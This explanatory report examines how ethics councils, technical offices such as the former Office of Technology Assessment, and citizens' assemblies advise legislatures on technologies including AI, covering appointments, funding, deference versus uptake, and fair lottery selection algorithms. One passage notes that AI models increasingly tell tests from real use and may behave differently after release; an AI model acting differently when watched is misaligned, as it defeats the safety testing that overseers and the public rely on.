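# Advisory councils and citizens' assemblies in democratic decisions on transformative technologies

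## What is an advisory council, and what does it mean to defer to one?

An advisory council is an unelected body that a government or legislature asks for information or recommendations, but that cannot make law. The term covers panels of scientists, offices of salaried analysts, assemblies of ordinary residents chosen by lottery, and commissions of philosophers, lawyers and doctors. Democracies have consulted them on nuclear power, embryo research, climate policy and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI), often because elected members had to decide on something that few of them understood.

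The United States Congress faces a question of this kind. In late 2026 three members of the House of Representatives, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one clause would let a federal testing centre hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. To vote on that clause confidently, a member would have to judge whether anyone can measure such growth, what might go wrong if it continued unchecked, and what the country would lose by slowing it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) admitted that he was "far from an expert" after four years of learning about AI, and he was not sure that everyone in Congress had made the same effort.

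Experts could tell Congress which tests track capabilities and how well, whether a limit on computing power would slow progress or merely redirect it, and how likely they think it is that AI systems will soon do most AI research. But they have no special standing on how much danger to accept for the sake of earlier medical discoveries. On that question, the answer of a bus driver who has had time to hear the evidence counts for as much as a computer scientist's, so Congress could put the question to a group of citizens. Some decisions involve both kinds of question. For example, the same draft would allow the Commerce Secretary to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, which requires both a forecast of the danger and a value judgement about whether to accept it.

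Politicians may also consult an outside body to share the blame for a decision, as well as to learn from it. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026), a doctoral study of citizens' assemblies on climate policy, describes politicians who already accept that a policy must change but fear the voters' reaction.

### Four kinds of body

An ethics council, usually appointed by a government or parliament, advises on moral questions raised by science and medicine. The United States has had a series of them since 1974. *A Broader Bioethics* (Schwartz, 2017) reports that they generally had twelve to fifteen members. The president or a deputy chose the members from the humanities, the sciences, law and the health professions, and a minority called themselves bioethicists. The government funded the councils and often set the topic, but left the members to reach their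 own conclusions.

A scientific panel assesses evidence but does not usually recommend laws. A current example is the group that produces a yearly review of AI risks, which world leaders requested at a summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to comment on drafts. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. If asked about the clause in the SAFE AI Act, a panel of this sort would explain what researchers know about the pace of progress and leave Congress to decide the bound.

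A technical office is a permanent staff of analysts who study technology for a legislature. The U.S. Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995. It also studied ethics commissions, in a 1993 background paper on biomedical ethics in public policy. A technical office works for the legislators who must vote, while American ethics councils have mostly answered to the president.

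A citizens' assembly brings together residents chosen by lot (sortition) to mirror the population. They hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts citizens' assemblies among its "representative deliberative processes", in which a broadly representative group weighs evidence and looks for common ground before it advises a public authority. Political scientists often call the wider group of such bodies "minipublics". Their members don't face elections or party conferences, which is much of their appeal on questions where the burdens of a decision come before its benefits.

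A regulator may employ as many scientists as an advisory council, but it also has the legal power to issue orders. The evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies belong with regulators, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a release based on their findings. So does the licensing authority in Schiff's own bill, the MONITOR Act, under which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. Courts also make binding decisions, but only in disputes that parties bring to them. Parliamentary committees are more like councils, since they call witnesses and write reports that do not bind the full chamber, but their members are elected and will vote on the bill they have examined.

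### Why some technologies are harder to decide on

Legislatures regularly vote on matters that most members could not explain, such as the safe dose of a drug or the load a bridge can carry. They can do so because the advice they receive is based on long experience, and because they can amend a bad rule the next year. For the technologies in this report, advisers have less experience to draw on, and a bad rule is harder to correct.

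Some harms persist even after the law changes. A heritable alteration to a human embryo can pass to descendants. Nuclear waste can remain hazardous long after the government that stored it is gone. Once a company has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy. Most legislatures learn by trial and error, but they may be unable to reverse a first mistake with technologies like these.

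There is also little past data to rely on. Decades of reactor operation have produced only a handful of serious accidents, and a new AI model has no history at all. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Testing before release helps less than it once did, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that passes a safety test may therefore behave differently once it is released.

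Experts disagree when data are thin, and a legislator cannot then settle the matter by asking who is best qualified. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The case for limiting growth looks quite different in each of those futures. In embryo research, the dispute is mostly moral. Biologists broadly agree on how an embryo develops, but people who accept the same biology still disagree about what an embryo is owed.

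The technology also changes quickly. The first edition of the AI review appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Over roughly that period, the length of coding task that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour, and newer models had far exceeded that by the end of 2026. Legislation moves more slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. When a mistake would be permanent, there is reason to wait for better evidence, but waiting may itself be a mistake if the technology is moving fast.

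Finally, the people who know most may stand to gain from the decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, notes that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including the company's own test suites and its internal monitoring for signs that research is accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was at least able to ask the company more than two dozen questions and read a draft of an internal review. A council without such access would know little more than the legislature it advises. Nuclear weapons posed a similar difficulty, with the state holding the secrets.

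### What advice can do

The most obvious effect of advice is to change the decision. In the 1970s an American ethics council wrote the Belmont Report, on protecting people who take part in research, and it became the basis for federal regulations. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) ranks this among the clearest successes of the American commissions. Such success is probably uncommon. Carol Weiss, a leading scholar of how governments use research, thought that it took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a policy decision directly.

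Weiss believed that research more often changes how officials understand a question. Ideas filter into their thinking over years, until they define a problem differently without remembering why. An advisory council might, for instance, lead Congress to ask how quickly a model's capabilities should grow inside a company before release, as well as whether the finished model is safe to release. But Weiss warned, in a passage that appears in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), that ideas that spread this way often reach officials oversimplified or wrong.

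A council can also put a matter on the agenda, or keep it off by writing about something else. Schwartz finds that American ethics councils wrote overwhelmingly about research with human subjects and about emerging biotechnologies, and almost nothing about access to health care or its quality. Schwartz suspects this choice may have helped produce similar gaps in bioethics as a whole.

The remaining effect is to justify a decision through symbolic use, which means citing the fact that one took advice without relying on what the advice contained. For example, a minister who has already settled on a bill might convene a panel and then mention it in the debate. The National Research Council describes a similar practice, in which organisations collect information only to persuade others of a fixed position or to delay action. It also sees some merit in politicians citing science to support what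 they already believe, since opponents find it harder to ignore an argument based on evidence and may have to answer with evidence of their own.

Real cases seldom fit only one of these descriptions. In 1994 President Clinton rejected the most controversial recommendation of a panel on embryo research within hours of its report, but adopted many of the others. Brian and Cook-Deegan argue that rejecting the recommendation helped Clinton politically, because his position to the panel's right looked moderate by comparison. Researchers also cannot simply ask politicians which effect the advice had on them. The National Research Council doubts that people who use research can draw such sharp distinctions themselves.

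### Telling deference from agreement

Uptake and deference are easy to confuse. Uptake is the share of an advisory body's recommendations that later appear in law or policy, whatever the cause. Deference means following the body's advice because the body gave it, when one would otherwise have acted differently.

Suppose a council on AI makes 100 recommendations, and two years later 60 of them are law. Its uptake is 60 per cent, and a minister can truthfully say that the government adopted most of its advice. But suppose 45 of the 60 were in bills that the government had drafted before the council first met and would have passed anyway. On those 45, the council and the government merely agreed. At most 15 recommendations can show deference, and the true number may be lower, because a court ruling or a newspaper scandal may have led the government to adopt some of them.

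The example also shows a problem with ranking councils by uptake. This council made 55 recommendations that the government was not already planning to carry out, and the government adopted 15 of them, or 27 per cent. A second council might make only 30 recommendations, all of them new, and see 15 become law. Its uptake would be 50 per cent, lower than the first council's overall uptake, although it may have changed just as much law and wasted far less of its members' time. A council could easily raise its uptake by recommending what the government already plans.

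Identifying deference therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advisory body. Pfeffer asks whether the decision would have been made, with the same substance and at the same time, if the body had never met. Uptake is the extent to which policy after the advice matches the recommendation. The effect of the advice is the difference between that policy and the policy that would have existed at the same date without the body. If policy already contained everything the body recommended, the recommendation normally added nothing. If policy after the advice contains none of the recommendation, the government did not take it up. Researchers need to estimate what policy would have been without the body only where policy moved towards the recommendation.

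Nobody can observe D*, so the estimate depends on documents from before the advice and on the testimony of officials who worked on the policy. Pfeffer weighs each piece of evidence by a ratio:

P(evidence | the advice had an effect) / P(evidence | it had none)

A minister's praise for a council has a ratio close to one, because ministers praise councils whether or not the advice changed anything. It is much stronger evidence when a credible official who worked on a bill confirms that a clause would not be there without the council. Advice can also have an effect when the government already planned to do what the council recommends. Governments drop plans, and a recommendation may rescue one that was about to fail, even though D₀ and D₁ look the same on paper. The ceiling of 15 in the invented example holds only because the 45 bills were certain to pass.

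Most research infers influence from the match between a body's text and later policy, as did 105 of the 131 studies of minipublics in one review that Pfeffer cites. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, attributes the method's popularity to the ease with which a researcher can apply it to many cases from a desk. But the method establishes only a correlation, and it is likely to overstate influence because decision-makers tend to pick proposals that suit the agenda they already had.

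The gap can be as wide in practice as in the invented example. Berlin's government reported that it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the 47 proposals from a 2022 citizens' assembly on climate. Pfeffer applied the counterfactual test and found two proposals that had changed a decision and two more that had helped change one alongside other causes. Four were too uncertain to classify. Of the 39 without effect, the government had ignored or rejected 14, and the other 25 matched policies that already existed or would have come anyway. The estimate rests on only nine responses from officials and other experts, and it stops at the election of February 2023, so it could miss slower effects. Even so, Pfeffer would have to have misjudged a great many proposals for the number that had an effect to approach 43.

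Even a proven effect on votes may not be deference in the strict sense, because a council can change votes by giving members reasons that they then hold as their own. One test is whether the same arguments in an anonymous memo would have moved the members just as far, in which case the council persuaded them and they did not defer to it. This test is hard to apply to a clause on the growth of AI capabilities, because few members could check the memo's arguments, and to be persuaded by them they would first have to take somebody's word for the facts.

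## How are ethics councils and technical offices set up?

Legislators often have to take an adviser's word, so it matters who chose the advisers, who pays their staff and who decides what they study. The law or decree that creates an advisory council usually settles these points. The German Ethics Council Act (2007) is a convenient example because it has only eleven short sections, most of which affect the council's independence or influence.

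### Legal basis and membership

Germany's federal government set up an ethics council on its own authority in 2001. The present council, which is based on the Act, replaced it in April 2008, according to the University of Erfurt's *Professor Cornelia Betsch appointed to the German Ethics Council*. The change made the council harder to abolish, because a government can usually dissolve a body it created itself but needs a parliamentary majority to repeal a law. American ethics councils have never had this security. *Activities of national bioethics committees during the COVID-19 pandemic* contrasts them with France's council, which became the first permanent one in 1983. According to Schwartz, the President's Council on Bioethics lasted from 2001 to 2009 and its successor from 2009 to 2016, each about as long as the presidency that created it.

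The German council has 26 seats. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, proposes half the members, the federal government proposes the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. No single politician can choose the whole council, whereas in the United States the president or a deputy has chosen every member. But the split gives the German council only limited protection, because the governing parties normally hold a majority in the Bundestag too. The opposition has a say only if the Bundestag divides its half among the parties, which the Act does not require.

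Members must be specialists in scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic or legal matters. Together they must represent a variety of ethical approaches and "a pluralist spectrum of opinion", although the Act names nobody to judge whether they do. Current members of a federal or state legislature or government may not serve, though former ones could.

Countries differ on whether politicians should sit on ethics councils. *Roles and functioning of the European Union National Ethics Councils* (Koporc, Sikorska and Puljak, 2026) surveyed councils in the European Union in 2024. Seven of them restricted their members from holding political office, while some others reserved seats for members of parliament from each party. Politicians who sit on a council can take its advice into parliament. But they may find it hard to reach a conclusion that their party dislikes,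 and the public may reasonably question whether the advice is independent.

Members of the German council serve for four years and may serve a second term. The Act lets them resign but sets out no way to dismiss them early, which frees them to criticise the government that proposed them. *Securing independence in global health oversight* lists clear criteria for appointing and dismissing members among the conditions for a committee's political independence. A possible second term weakens members' protection a little, since those who want one have a reason not to annoy the body that would propose them again. A single longer term would remove this incentive, but the council would lose experienced members.

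A government can also weaken a council by leaving seats empty. The Islamic theologian Muna Tatari left the German council in March 2025. The government had the right to propose her successor, who took up the seat only in April 2026, according to a German Ethics Council press release (2026). There is no sign that the government meant to obstruct the council, but the council was one member short for more than a year, and the Act sets no deadline for filling a seat. Members of other European councils told Koporc and colleagues that they had faced political obstruction, including delayed reappointments.

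### The 2004 dispute over the President's Council on Bioethics

The American council that advised George W. Bush shows how much depends on the power to appoint members. In 2002 it voted ten to seven for a four-year moratorium on cloning human embryos for medical research. The seven in the minority would have allowed the research under regulation. They included Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, and William May, a medical ethicist.

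On 27 February 2004 the White House replaced both of them and named three new members: the neurosurgeon Benjamin Carson and the political scientists Peter Lawler and Diana Schaub. Schaub had publicly condemned research that destroys embryos, and Lawler had written against abortion. Blackburn accused the administration of stacking the council with people who would agree with it, and argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that politics was distorting the scientific advice the president received.

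Leon Kass, the council's chairman, replied in the *Washington Post* that politics had not driven the changes. He wrote that the council was about to turn to other subjects, and that nobody knew what the new members thought about those. The White House could also point out that the old members' terms had expired in January, so it had broken no rule by declining to renew them.

Kass's defence has some merit, because opponents of research cloning already had a majority and the president did not need new members to win that vote. But the council also had to describe the state of stem cell science, and Blackburn, one of its few working laboratory biologists, had complained that its drafts presented the science incompletely. The remaining members could also see what had happened to two colleagues who disagreed with the president's position. Whatever the reason for it, that could make them more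 cautious without anyone ordering them to be.

Under the German rules, a government could also decline to propose a critic for a second term. It could do so directly only for its own half of the seats, because the Bundestag nominates members for the other half.

### Agenda, money and publicity

The German council may write an opinion at the request of the Bundestag or the government, or on its own initiative. The power to act on its own initiative lets it raise questions that politicians would rather avoid. This power is common in Europe, where 24 of the 26 councils that Koporc and colleagues surveyed could publish unrequested advice. A government can more easily silence a council that can only respond to requests, because it can stop making them. One council reported that public authorities had consulted it "only once in 20 years".

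The Deutscher Ethikrat's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), describes how the council uses this freedom. In January 2025 its members presented five possible topics in a public session, and the next day they voted to begin with long-term care and neurotechnology. They set aside proposals on pregnancy and on the end of life. In October the president of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner, wrote to ask for advice on social media and young people. The council first discussed the matter in December and chose a faster procedure, the "ad hoc recommendation", which its rules reserve for urgent occasions. Members had no duty to accept the request, but a council has good reason to answer politicians' questions if it wants them to read its work.

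A council's budget can limit it as much as its mandate does. The German council had €2 million in 2025. The money came from the Bundestag's budget, which makes it harder for a minister to punish an unwelcome opinion by cutting the funds. Members receive €500 per session and serve alongside their ordinary jobs. The council's office had twelve staff, four of them half-time. Four of the twelve were scientific officers, two of whom worked half-time. An office of this size could review the literature, commission studies and help write a long opinion, but it could not run its own tests of a new technology.

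The German council is well resourced by European standards. The councils in the 2024 survey had an average of four full-time equivalent staff, and five had no money. Councils with small budgets depend on volunteers and unpaid experts, some of whom will have an interest in the outcome. The German council's rules of procedure require members to declare their interests on its website. If a member and the chair cannot agree whether there is a conflict of interest, the rest of the council decides in that member's absence.

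The Act also opens the council's deliberations to the public, but allows the council to meet in private and publish the results. In practice, the working groups that draft the opinions always meet in private, so the public can watch members debate a topic but can't see how they arrive at the text. Privacy makes it easier for members to change their minds or admit ignorance, but harder for outsiders to spot pressure from a ministry or an industry. American law provides for more openness. Schwartz notes that the Federal Advisory Committee Act gives the public access to the proceedings, materials and deliberations of ethics councils, and the right to comment on their work.

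### Must anyone reply?

The German council sends each opinion to the Bundestag and the government before publishing it, and members who disagree may say so in the text. The council must also report to both every year on its activities. The Act does not require the Bundestag or the government to debate or answer an opinion, explain why they rejected it, or report what they did with the advice.

France gives its council a firmer place in lawmaking than Germany does. President François Mitterrand created the council by decree in 1983, and since 2011 the law has required a public debate before any reform on ethical problems raised by biology, medicine or health care. The council organises this debate, which must include citizens' conferences, and reports on it to parliament. Legislators can ignore the report, but it will reach them while a reform is under discussion. A German opinion of the same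 quality may appear in a year when no minister plans to legislate.

Most European councils are closer to the German model, with a mandate to advise but no formal role in legislation. A duty to reply to a council's recommendations would restrict a parliament very little, since it could comply by giving reasons for doing nothing. It would at least leave a public record of those reasons, which researchers could later compare with the council's advice. But the replies could become a formality, because civil servants can draft a response to every recommendation without any minister having considered one.

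### How typical is the German council?

Most countries have given their ethics councils far fewer resources. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) contacted 146 national committees in early 2018 and received responses from 87, in 84 countries. The median committee had 15 members and issued two reports, opinions or recommendations a year. Committees had a median of two full-time-equivalent staff and said they needed a median of four.

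Governments appointed the members of 61 of the 87 committees and funded 56. Fifteen committees worked under direct government oversight. These ties may help explain why only 35 committees (40.2 per cent) expressed no concern about their independence. Twenty-one committees made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017.

Some of the committees behind that last figure may hardly have been advisory councils, which would make it less damning. Hummel, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide*, found 124 national committees and classed 41 as bodies that mainly review research projects. Such a committee can spend all year deciding whether drug trials may go ahead and never advise a minister. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene (2017), in *International Capacity‐Building Initiatives for National Bioethics Committees*,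 describe committees in several of the newer EU states that both review research and give advice. They suggest that in a small country with little money for bioethics, the extra work may help a committee survive. They also worry that some poorer countries create a committee mainly to comply with an international recommendation.

Another weakness of the survey is that the committees described themselves. A representative may exaggerate a shortage of staff in the hope of getting more, or play down interference from the government that appointed the committee. Also, 59 committees did not take part. Inactive committees are presumably less likely to answer a questionnaire, so the situation worldwide could be worse than the results suggest.

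The 2024 survey by Koporc and colleagues is newer, but it covers only EU members, so it cannot show whether committees elsewhere have improved. Twenty-six councils in 23 countries responded. Twenty had formal protection for their independence, and 21 issued opinions that no outside body could revise. Only 13 of the 43 council members and staff who gave their personal views agreed that their council had enough money to do its job.

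In the same survey, 35 of the 43 thought decision-makers took their council's opinions into account when relevant. This is weak evidence of influence, because people are poor judges of how much their own work matters.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technical offices face a different problem of independence, since the people they serve are also the most likely to interfere. The United States Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because it depended on the executive branch for expert advice about programmes that branch wanted funded. During the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the office's design in detail.

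A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set the office's policies. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could remove the director early. The director sat on the board but had no vote. A separate council, made up of outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies, could review the office's work when the board asked.

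A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, acting alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority-party member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. Staff gathered evidence with help from contractors and an advisory panel, on which they deliberately put experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other. The finished report set out options for Congress without recommending one. In just over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its annual budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million.

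At first, the board's equal split between the parties gave both of them influence over the office instead of keeping politics out. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The office recovered only after the board stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. By 1984 it was confident enough to refuse when the Pentagon asked it to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

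### Why Congress closed it, and what came next

Republicans, who had promised to shrink the government, won both chambers of Congress in November 1994. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment. Critics also thought that the office's reports came too slowly to keep up with legislation, that some were biased, and that the office served only a narrow group in Congress. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995.

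Goldman attributes the closure to a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress had ever used the office. The Federation of American Scientists supports its revival, so it has some reason to prefer an explanation that a better design could fix. But the explanation is plausible because, under the rule on requests, the office worked mainly for committees. Most members had never commissioned anything from it and could name little they would lose if it closed. The office's distance from politicians had made it trustworthy, but may also have left it with few supporters.

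A secure legal basis does little to keep a council running unless its budget is also secure. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still legally exists and could reopen if Congress funded it and appointed a board.

Part of the OTA's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 it opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. GAO was clearly working on a smaller scale in those years than the OTA, which produced 750 documents. The two totals are not directly comparable, however, because many of the OTA's documents were much shorter than a full assessment.

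Members of Congress have tried for more than two decades to bring back the original Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) describes a bill from 2003–2004 to restore its funding. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Thirty-four House Democrats asked for the same amount in May 2025, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported.

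In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published two draft bills for members of Congress to take up. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology office permanent, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science and technology adviser for Congress.

The latest attempt is a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, which Representative Mark Takano introduced in late October 2026 with one Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff could include scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it.

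The two-week limit responds to the complaint that the old office was slow. An office could meet the limit when a member wants to know what a technical term means or which studies exist. Unless it had already done the research, it would struggle to say in two weeks how regulators might measure the growth of AI capabilities, the question that the SAFE AI Act raises. Staff from AI companies might know the answer sooner, but they would be advising on rules for an industry they expected to return to within the year.

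Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has survived with a more modest design. It began in 1989 with outside funding, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its board includes members of both chambers and outside scientists. The office is best known for its four-page briefings. Its own advisers or doctoral students on short fellowships write them, and outside experts review them. Any member can read one before a debate without persuading a committee chair to request a study. This gives far more politicians a reason to value the office, and cutting its small staff would save little money. But the briefings are less thorough than OTA assessments, which could take more than a year because OTA staff commissioned new analysis and worked through disagreements between experts. Four pages have room for little more than a summary of what experts have already published.

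## How are citizens' assemblies chosen and run?

Politicians don't pick the members of a citizens' assembly, so nobody can accuse a president of stacking it, the charge Blackburn made against the White House. But somebody still decides whom to invite, which groups must have seats, what question the members will answer and which experts they will hear, and each of these choices can affect the result.

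### From invitation to lottery

In May 2023, the Bundestag voted by 402 to 251, with 12 abstentions, to set up an assembly on nutrition policy. *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023) describes how the organisers drew 82 municipalities by lot and invited 19,327 of their residents at random. Of these, 2,220 (11.5 per cent) volunteered for the 160 seats. The Bundestag had set quotas for region, size of municipality, gender, age, education and attitude to vegan or vegetarian food. An algorithm put together 1,000 possible assemblies that met the quotas, and the president of the Bundestag drew number 187 in a public lottery.

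A response rate of 11.5 per cent is unusually high. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues put the typical rate at 2 to 5 per cent in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). For Britain's national climate assembly of 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9 per cent) volunteered.

Invitations can be hard to distribute fairly. In Nordic countries, organisers can draw names directly from central population registers. British and American organisers use postal lists, and the American lists under-represent rural areas and households that do not speak English, among others. In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, so organisers have to ask each one for access. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025), in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, worked with German organisers who wanted to send 20,000 letters to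 at most 80 municipalities, an average of at least 250 each, while giving every resident the same chance of receiving one. But many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about a tenth of their residents, so a village of 1,000 might accept only 100 letters. To give its residents an equal chance, the lottery must pick the village two and a half times as often as it would if the village accepted 250. Gölz and colleagues designed algorithms that make these adjustments for all the municipalities at once.

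### Who volunteers

People who accept an invitation differ from those who ignore it. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer for the British climate assembly. Quotas can correct such imbalances only for traits the organisers ask about, and only if enough people with each trait volunteer. People who were "not at all concerned" about the climate would have held six or seven of the 110 British seats in proportion to their share of the population, but only four volunteered.

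In the German assembly, quotas worked for education, but members differed from the population on traits that had no quota. *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“ Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Abschlussbericht Teil 1* (Sack, Freier and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation commissioned by the Bundestag, compared the two groups. People with little formal education, whom such processes usually miss, made up 23 per cent of both. There was no quota for migration background, and only about 10 per cent of the members who answered a survey had one, compared with 30 per cent of the population. Members were also more likely to place themselves on the political left (29 per cent against 20) and less likely to place themselves on the right (10 against 16). Only 16 per cent distrusted other people, compared with 43 per cent of the public.

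The political figures come from only 94 members, so the shortfall on the right is about six people. The gap in trust is too large to dismiss as a matter of a few people. An assembly can fairly be called representative in the traits for which it has quotas, but in other respects it may reflect the kind of person who is willing to spend several weekends discussing policy with strangers. If Congress asked an assembly how much risk from AI to accept, members' trust in other people could well affect their answers more than their home state.

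Members also drop out. Of the 157 people on the German assembly's list, 111 attended the whole final weekend, which coincided with a rail strike. The mix of education levels hardly changed.

### Sharing the chances fairly

Suppose that half the population has a degree, and that eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for a panel of four. A simple lottery would give each volunteer a 40 per cent chance, but only 13 per cent of draws would produce a panel with two of each. If the organisers require two of each, the chances become:

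Graduate: 2 seats / 8 volunteers = 25 per cent

Non-graduate: 2 seats / 2 volunteers = 100 per cent

This is less unfair to the graduates than it looks if we count from the invitation. Suppose the organisers invited 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates. Two people from each group got a seat, so invitees in both groups had the same average chance of 2 per cent. The quota cancels out the difference in willingness to volunteer. The 2020 paper on self-selection extends this idea to many traits by estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation and giving better odds to those who were less likely. A graduate who is certain to accept still has worse odds than an equally keen non-graduate, and no selection method can avoid this while the quota is in place.

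A second kind of unfairness is avoidable. The quota requires two graduates but does not specify which two, so a program could always seat the same pair and give the other six no chance. Older selection programs sometimes came close to this. They added members one at a time, in a way meant to avoid breaking a quota later, and did not control anyone's overall chance. Flanigan and colleagues tested one widely used program on data from ten real assemblies and found that in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance. One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. The average chance was 6.4 per cent, but for the least likely volunteers it was 0.03 per cent or less. Those with very low chances tended to combine several traits that were common among the volunteers.

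LEXIMIN, an algorithm developed by Flanigan and colleagues, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example, it would give every graduate a 25 per cent chance. A real assembly has far too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few that meet the quotas and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then looks for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates. When no such panel exists, the lottery is as fair as possible, and the program draws the winning panel. For the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 per cent.

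Organisers can also turn the result into 1,000 numbered panels and draw one in public, much as the Bundestag did. Volunteers can then check their odds, since somebody on 47 of the panels has a 4.7 per cent chance of being chosen. This makes it hard for organisers to rig the final draw, although they still choose the quotas.

LEXIMIN has a weakness, which is that volunteers can gain by lying. If one graduate in the example claims to have no degree, three people appear to compete for the two non-graduate seats, and the liar's chance rises from 25 to 67 per cent. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that LEXIMIN raises low chances without limiting high ones, so a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce may even be able to guarantee a seat. Their alternative, Goldilocks, makes the following sum as small as possible:

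highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

In the example, the sum is 100/40 + 40/25 = 4.1, and the quota prevents any algorithm from reducing it. Real assemblies usually leave algorithms more room to reduce the sum. On data from several of them, Goldilocks gave the volunteers least likely to be selected nearly as good a chance as LEXIMIN did, while keeping the highest chances close to the lowest achievable level. Goldilocks reduces how much volunteers can gain by lying, but it cannot detect lies.

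The newest method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, compare it to drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, although their program finds a panel much faster. LEXIMIN uses relatively few panels, so two volunteers can end up always being chosen together or never together. The new method largely avoids this and leaves organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. But it makes individual chances less equal than LEXIMIN does, unless organisers use a variant that fixes those chances in advance. The method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed on those with unusually many quotas.

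### From question to final report

The organisers' influence continues once the members meet. The question they put to the assembly can favour some answers over others. Asking citizens how Congress should limit the growth of AI capabilities, for example, would assume that Congress should limit it. The Bundestag asked its assembly what the state should do about nutrition, given the tension between personal freedom and responsibility to society, and wanted it to focus on measures within federal power. This question was at least public, and members of parliament had voted on it, but it was so broad that the organisers and members had a lot to sort out in nine meetings.

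Experts can steer an assembly by presenting some options and leaving out others, and members who are new to the subject may not notice the omissions. Members of the German assembly heard lectures, had support from a scientific advisory board, and questioned 17 members of the Bundestag from all its parliamentary groups. In *Ergebnisse in Kürze*, Sack and colleagues (2024) found that providing a range of expert views at short notice was a challenge for the organisers. They recommend appointing a board that covers the breadth of the debate before an assembly starts, and consulting interest groups about the main arguments and possible measures.

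Most of the discussion took place in groups of up to eight, with facilitators. A facilitator who merges two ideas or passes over another can affect which ideas reach the full assembly. The evaluators judged the facilitation to be neutral on the whole, and men and women spoke for about the same amount of time. The evaluators were more critical of the voting. Many members were unhappy with the procedure, and some complained about time pressure, the counting of minority votes and the return of topics that the assembly had already voted out.

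Organisers also have to choose a voting threshold. In January 2024, 113 members voted on the nine final recommendations. With that many voters, a simple majority takes 57 votes, two-thirds takes 76 and four-fifths takes 91. Meeting a high threshold shows parliament that a proposal has broad support, but the threshold may eliminate bold proposals that most members want. Organisers should announce the threshold at the start, because if they choose it after seeing the drafts, they may also be choosing which proposals pass.

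The German assembly's final report included recommendations, rejected proposals and two minority positions, so legislators can see where members disagreed. The evaluators suggested clearer voting rules and a small group of members that others could take complaints to.

### The Swiss assembly on AI

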